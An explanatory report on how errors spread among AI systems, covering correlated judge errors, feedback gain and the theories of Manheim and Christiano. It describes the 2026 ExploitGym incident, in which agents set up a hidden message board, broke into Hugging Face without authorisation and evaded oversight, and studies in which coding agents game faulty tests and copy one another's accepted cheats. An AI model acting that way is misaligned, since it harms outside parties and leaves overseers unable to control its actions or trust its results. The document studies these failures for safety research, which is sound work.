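$$L_2 - V = S_1 - V = (L_1 - V) + (S_1 - L_1)$$

When a second model is trained on the first model's scores, the first model's robustness error becomes part of the second model's specification error. For example, the reward model gave the padded answer from the first section a 9, although raters would have given it a 2. A second model that learns to copy the 9 has no robustness error on that answer, and relabelling the answer with the first model returns another 9. To find the mistake, the developer has to go back to the raters behind the first model.

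A model trained on another model's labels doesn't copy all of that model's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, using 12 pairs. The stronger models gained more on tasks where their own mistakes differed more from the weaker models' mistakes. Mistakes that both models already share are presumably the hardest to remove this way.

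Systems that share a grader, or that learned from similar data, can fail together without any contact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates firms that rank the same applicants for the same job and each interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance of getting no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. Accurate rankings would also agree, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, but a mistake that the models share can deny someone every interview.

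A system can search for states that a competing system scores too highly, as KataGo's adversary did. A merchant's program could do the same to an online shop's ranking model by trying thousands of product descriptions and keeping those that reach the top.

### Manheim's five types of failure

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extends his earlier work with Garrabrant on Goodhart's law to several agents. Every agent relies on a simplified model of the world, which also simplifies the behaviour of other agents. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some situations harms its own results because of what other agents do, whether or not they intend harm.

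| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents jointly change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate | Fishing fleets in separate regions together cause a collapse in fish stocks |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals are compatible | Scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent picks situations that the victim's model handles badly | A chess program chooses the openings its opponent plays worst |
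| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | A seller posts fake reviews |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls a system the victim runs on or relies on | An intruder changes the victim's reward function or stored labels |

In one of Manheim's toy models of accidental steering, each agent sees only its own contribution. The shared result is a constant plus the sum of the contributions until that sum passes a threshold, after which it is the constant minus the sum. If the constant and the threshold are both 100, six agents that contribute 15 each produce a result of 190. A seventh raises the sum to 105, and the result falls to −5. Each agent's own metric still reads 15, so no agent can tell from it that the result has fallen.

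His models of adversarial optimisation include one in which the opponent never touches the victim. The victim's metric is its goal plus an irrelevant feature *X*, and the opponent selects for its own goal multiplied by *X*:

$$M_V = G_V + X, \qquad M_O = G_O \cdot X$$

Suppose a shop's ranking model favours long descriptions, so *X* is length relative to the average. A wholesaler writes the descriptions for both its own brand and a rival's, and it makes its own long and the rival's short. The wholesaler benefits only when the shop picks the highest-ranked products, which now tend to be the wholesaler's.

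Manheim leaves out failures caused by unanticipated bias in training data, so his list includes the spread of errors through labels only where an opponent interferes. He thinks quantilisers can help prevent accidental overoptimisation by an agent, but not exploitation by other agents or failures caused by their interaction. In the threshold model, the combined total for seven agents can still reach 105 even when each is cautious.

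### Christiano's two kinds of catastrophe

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, applied similar reasoning to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of his account, the failure is gradual. Machine learning helps more with goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, than with goals they can't, such as reducing actual crime. A police force that optimised for few complaints would eventually suppress complaints and hide its own failures. This is a specification failure, because the statistics themselves make the outcome look better than it is.

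Christiano expects people to correct such proxies for a while. As the systems become more complex, automated systems that pursue measurable goals will also do this work. He thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second part concerns policies that seek influence. Such a policy would score well in training because good scores are a way to gain influence, so a developer could not easily remove it by selecting for good behaviour. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a policy, but finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

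Christiano describes a disaster that begins with a local shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when society depends too heavily on automation to recover. A few automated systems fail, which pushes the conditions facing the others further from their training distribution, and they start failing too. He adds that people and institutions also break down in unfamiliar conditions.

Ordinary robustness failures could spread in the same way and cause a cascade without any influence-seeking. Influence-seeking makes the aftermath worse, because people would then face capable systems they probably could not get rid of. It also gives the systems a reason to stop cooperating at the same moment. The likelihood of such a cascade depends on how often systems make the same mistakes and how many further failures each failure causes.

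### How often models make the same mistake

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, the second check misses a tenth of what the first let through, so 1% of bad outputs pass both. If they make the same errors, the second check adds nothing and 10% get through. In general, for miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an error correlation of ρ,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

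With miss rates of 10%, a correlation of 0.2 lets 2.8% of bad outputs through, and a correlation of 0.56 lets 6% through.

Researchers often express the loss as the number of independent judges that a panel of *n* is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

This number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges a developer adds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for product data, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of real events.

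| Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts | Labelling product data | 0.36 | 2.6 |
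| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items were drawn from those people disagreed on most, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Differences in item difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

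Voting among models therefore helps less than developers might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of questions at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. Voting did help in *SynthAVE*, where the panel outperformed each of its members.

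Shared mistakes also distort grading. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Developers often try to clean training data by keeping only examples on which judges agree, but this doesn't remove the errors that judges share. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on a policy trained by DPO. Once contamination reached 20%, the gap in implicit reward between better and worse answers shrank, but they detected no change in how often the policy preferred the better answer.

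Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models and found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues report the same trend. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that in general progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones.

Joint failures can become less common even as the correlation between errors rises, if the total number of errors falls fast enough. Hossain and colleagues tested six frontier models, which averaged 89% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.44, and five small open models, which averaged 66% accuracy with a correlation of 0.20. By the formula above, two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 5.5% of the comparisons, and two open judges on about 16%. But on a dataset of safety comparisons, where the frontier models were hardly more accurate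 than the open ones, the figure is about 19% for either pair.

### When a disturbance grows

Systems that respond to each other can also amplify a small error. Suppose two sellers use programs that set prices in response to each other. The first program raises its price by $1.30 for every dollar that the second seller's price is above its usual level. The second program raises its price by 90 cents for every dollar that the first seller's price is above its usual level. Each trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance by 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17. This product is the loop's gain *g*, and after *k* trips the disturbance is $g^k$ times its original size.

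An error of $10 grows to $48 after ten trips. If the first program adds only 80 cents per dollar, the gain is 0.72 and the $10 shrinks to 37 cents. Neither seller can tell from their own program whether an error will grow or shrink, because that depends on the two programs' effects multiplied together. Manheim mentions a real pair of pricing programs on Amazon that drove a biology book's price to tens of millions of dollars.

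A feedback loop with a gain below 1 can still do damage if new error enters in each round. Manheim cites the writer Cathy O'Neil's example of a program that predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents. Police patrol those areas more and find more crime, and the program trains on the new figures. Suppose the program adds a bias of 2% in each round and 80% of the existing bias returns through the crime figures, a gain of 0.8. The total bias then approaches 2%/(1 − 0.8), or 10%.

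The same threshold applies when failures spread outwards. If each failed system has 20 others that depend on it, and each of those has a 4% chance of failing as a result, one failure causes 0.8 more on average, for an expected total of five including the first. With a 6% chance, the average is 1.2 and the cascade can keep growing until no systems are left to fail. Shared errors change the pattern even if the average stays at 0.8. If all 20 systems have the same weakness, there is a 4% chance that they all fail and otherwise none do, so a long quiet period may precede a large failure.

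Researchers have begun to measure amplification among language-model agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) defines an amplification factor for false claims passed along a chain of agents, with values below 1 meaning the errors fade. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six common multi-agent frameworks and found that a single planted error could lead to widespread failure. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used estimates of how individual agents respond to errors to predict the errors' effect on the final answer. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the results directly. Measuring individual agents can therefore help locate those that need correcting.

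### What could stop a cascade

The argument against expecting cascades is that most links between systems weaken errors. If a loop has a gain of 1.2 and human reviewers stop 30% of the disturbance each time around, the gain falls to 0.84 and the disturbance shrinks. The reviewers don't have to catch everything, but they have to keep up and recognise what is wrong. Manheim thought in 2018 that human oversight was already infeasible in many systems. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that large numbers of fast, expert AI systems could make the world hard for people to understand, and that the work of understanding it may also be automated.

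Differences in design also help. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models by compressing their answers together, since texts with common patterns take up less space. They measured how much more often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks than chance would predict. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the excess was 0.167 for the most similar models and 0.086 for the most different. They did not test whether combining dissimilar models makes a system more reliable.

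A weak judge can still be useful if its errors differ from those of the first judge. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier and open models had a correlation of only 0.07. By the earlier formula, a frontier judge and an open judge would both be wrong on about 4.8% of comparisons, slightly fewer than two frontier judges would. But they would disagree on about 35% of comparisons, compared with 11% for two frontier judges, and somebody would have to settle those cases.

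Slower links don't change the gain, but they give people more time to act. At a gain of 1.17, a disturbance takes about 15 trips to grow tenfold. That is 15 seconds if the programs complete a trip every second, and 15 weeks if the sellers update their prices by hand once a week.

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts a system when some reading leaves a set range, such as the rule that stops trading on a stock exchange after a steep fall. A price cap would stop the two sellers' programs whatever the gain. But a circuit breaker works only if the failure changes the reading. One set to trip when KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell would usually trip too late, and one set to trip when a reward model's score fell would not trip at all during overoptimisation. Xie and colleagues instead added a layer that tracks where claims in the agents' messages came from, which suppressed the spread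 of errors without changing how the agents were organised.

Those who expect cascades to fade must assume that these safeguards still work in a large disturbance, when reviewers are busiest and the systems are furthest from familiar conditions. They must also assume that people could manage without the systems if they switched them off. Christiano disputes the second assumption in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), arguing that once people have delegated work to enormous numbers of AI systems, they will eventually be unable to reverse the decision.

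Those who expect cascades to grow must assume that the gain rises above 1 as conditions become stranger, and that enough systems share the same weaknesses. The measured correlations give some support to the second assumption, but they come from test questions rather than from connected systems under stress. Manheim described the failures up to 2018 as minimally disruptive and thought this was because the agents then in use were simple. Christiano warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a catastrophe. A record of small failures that faded is evidence about the gain only for small disturbances, so it does not settle whether larger ones would grow. Researchers could test the first assumption by planting larger and larger errors in a closed group of agents and checking whether the gain increases.

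## Chains of failure that have been observed

In a cascade of learned reward models, an optimiser would find a state that one reward model over-scores, and the outcome would then make a second one fail. None of the following episodes is a documented case of this, but each contains part of the mechanism. The first two, a pricing loop on Amazon and a stock market crash, involved fixed rules and a mixture of people and programs. In the later ones, AI agents tried to satisfy a scorer that was either a fixed set of tests or something nobody has shown to be a learned model.

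### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

In 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Eisen recalls in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

The new copies belonged to two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Braverman (2011), in *Amazon's $24m book*, quotes Eisen's explanation of what happened next. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The gain of the loop is the product of the two multipliers:

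$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 = 1.2684$$

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day. If bordeebook was already following its rule when the laboratory first looked, its copy cost about $2.20 million that day.

| Days later | Growth | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $2.20 million |
| 1 | 1.27 | $2.79 million |
| 3 | 2.04 | $4.49 million |
| 5 | 3.28 | $7.22 million |
| 10 | 10.78 | $23.70 million |

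The calculation fits the recorded prices. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes Eisen as saying that both copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million on the second day. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's guess about the purpose of the rules, which makes each rule look sensible. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Bordeebook probably had no copy and would have had to buy one after selling it, so it asked for more than the going price. If bordeebook had added only 0.1% instead of 27%, the gain would have been just below 1 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

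Neither program searched for anything or learned from labels, so the terms specification and robustness apply only loosely. The closest match is a specification failure, because both programs followed their rules exactly and neither rule capped the price. The error spread because each program used the other's output as its input.

According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, the escalation ended when somebody at profnath noticed the price and cut it to $106.23, and bordeebook's program automatically followed to $134.97. The correction spread through the same link as the error. But the cut did not change the gain, so if both sellers had kept their rules, bordeebook's price would have passed a million dollars again 38 days later.

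### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). That September, the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their explanation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how a trader set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect an existing holding of shares. The trader used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts within 20 minutes.

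A program that sells a fixed share of the volume sells less when fewer people are trading, but it sells more when traders quickly pass the same contracts to one another, because that also raises volume. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within a minute. In the next minute, the program sells an extra 0.9 contracts for each one it sold, a gain of 0.9, so the effect fades. If each contract changes hands twelve times, the gain is 1.08 and the selling speeds up. These numbers are invented, but the regulators' staff drew a similar lesson. In conclusions reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), they warn that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much) and that automated programs can quickly erode liquidity when they interact.

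The program used a signal in conditions where the signal no longer meant what it usually did, which resembles a robustness failure, although the program did not optimise a learned score. The selling then spread as other firms' programs and human traders responded to prices and volumes. About 250 firms traded E-mini contracts between 2pm and 3pm that day, so no single scorer can account for the crash.

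The cause is also in dispute. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders he intended to cancel. The following year, he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. The two explanations are compatible, since false orders could have weakened the market before the large sale, but they differ in who is to blame.

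An automatic circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped stop the fall by pausing E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The circuit breaker worked because the failure showed up in the price it monitored.

### An attack to find out how a scorer worked

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many began to cooperate, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

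OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate by leaving messages in a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted for them. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

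Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify them.

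METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to agents' attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver. It also reports that many agents continued the attack days after they had obtained the right flag, because of their beliefs about the grader.

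Those beliefs were false, and the learned grader that the agents tried to fool did not exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the effort gained the agents nothing. The scorer did have a specification failure, because it would have accepted a flag obtained by cheating. There is no evidence that it was a learned model, and a simple comparison with the correct flag would have behaved the same way.

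Optimisation may have contributed earlier, during training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs behind the main model in the incident, and thinks the rewards may have encouraged the later behaviour. A flawed reward could plausibly have led to an attack on another company in this way, but OpenAI's evidence does not show that the rewards came from a learned reward model.

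Messages then spread the behaviour from agent to agent. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group. One agent paused because it had no authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part.

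METR and Redwood Research estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Because most of the agents were copies with the same weaknesses, a message that persuaded one was likely to persuade most of the others. The episode shows how quickly a goal can spread among copies, but it is much weaker evidence about spread between systems from different developers.

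The agents continued despite several opportunities to stop them. A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to an earlier message board, but the responders on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took the package store offline, which cleared the board, but the agents had built a new board by 8 July. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to blogger Philipp Dubach's summary of its timeline. OpenAI did not notice the continuing activity inside its own network until 19 July. It then stopped the evaluations and disabled the message channels. None of these measures corrected the agents' false belief about the scorer.

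The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They warn that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it studied, and may have deliberately misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives.

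### Coding agents that copied an accepted cheat

Researchers can't rerun the Hugging Face incident with different messages, but they can vary the messages in smaller tasks. In the November preprint *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code that targeted particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

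Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. In the main version, an automatic label marked code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw a cheat labeled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

These two figures appear to come from live teams, whose records depended on what teammates happened to do. A problem that led one agent to cheat may also have led the next to cheat, in which case the figures overstate the effect of copying. In another experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record.

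| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single example still made a large difference, but Luna, the model that produced the earlier 94% and 4% rates, now cheated in 44% of cases without one. This may be due to a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents with an empty record that weren't given the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

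This was purely a specification failure, because the tests supplied both the label and the score. The next agent then received the tests' wrong result from the record as part of its input. This is similar to how one model's verdicts become another's training labels, except that the agents' weights never changed.

The record could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating was allowed and by showing working code. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the label. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the apparent permission mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another test, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Correcting the score left the example in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there still cheated.

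Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had labelled it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, about 40% per round. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. The agent that always cheated can't explain all of the early cases, because its six neighbours made up at most about 3% of the 191. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends strongly on the task.

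The experiments have other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran Luna. Language models judged which submissions were cheating, without being given the experimental condition. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also weakened when a new agent took over. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent received only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

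### A shortcut learned through training

Vaid's agents copied a cheat that no training had taught them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) started with agents that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. They first trained four small open models on documents about the test software, then rewarded them for passing tests that a program could manipulate. All four models learned to manipulate the tests. The researchers identified the false passes with a stricter set of tests that they never used in training.

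Hu and colleagues then showed passing code from two of these models to other models as examples from different tasks. With ten examples from one of the two, Claude Opus 4.7 used a similar trick in 85% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about three quarters. GPT-5.5 almost never did, but when it failed at first and received the test results, it cheated in 25% of cases.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a cheat spreads along a chain in which each agent learns from the one before. Suppose a small share *x* of the passing submissions are cheats, and the next agent sees *k* of them. Its chance of seeing one cheat is about *kx*. Let θ be the probability that it then cheats successfully, and *u* the probability that it passes when it sees no cheats. The share of cheats among its own passing submissions is then approximately

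$$x_{next} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\, x$$

The factor *kθ*/*u* is the gain of the chain. With five examples and θ = 0.1, the gain is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, so the cheat dies out. If they solve only 30% honestly, the gain is 1.67 and the cheat spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it.

In the experiments, honest solutions usually diluted the cheats on the full set of tasks. But on hard tasks, one kind of cheat became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original source had left, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

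These experiments include more of the mechanism than the other cases do. Optimisation found an error in a score, and the resulting behaviour spread to models from other companies. But the score came from fixed tests, and Hu and colleagues had taught the source models about the weaknesses in advance.

As one proposed remedy, they had separate language models review each submission before release. These reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. When the reviewers could see that a submission had passed the original tests, most of them let more cheats through, so the fixed tests' error made a learned judge more likely to err. To show a cascade between learned scorers, researchers would have to replace the fixed tests with a learned reward model and find the same effect.
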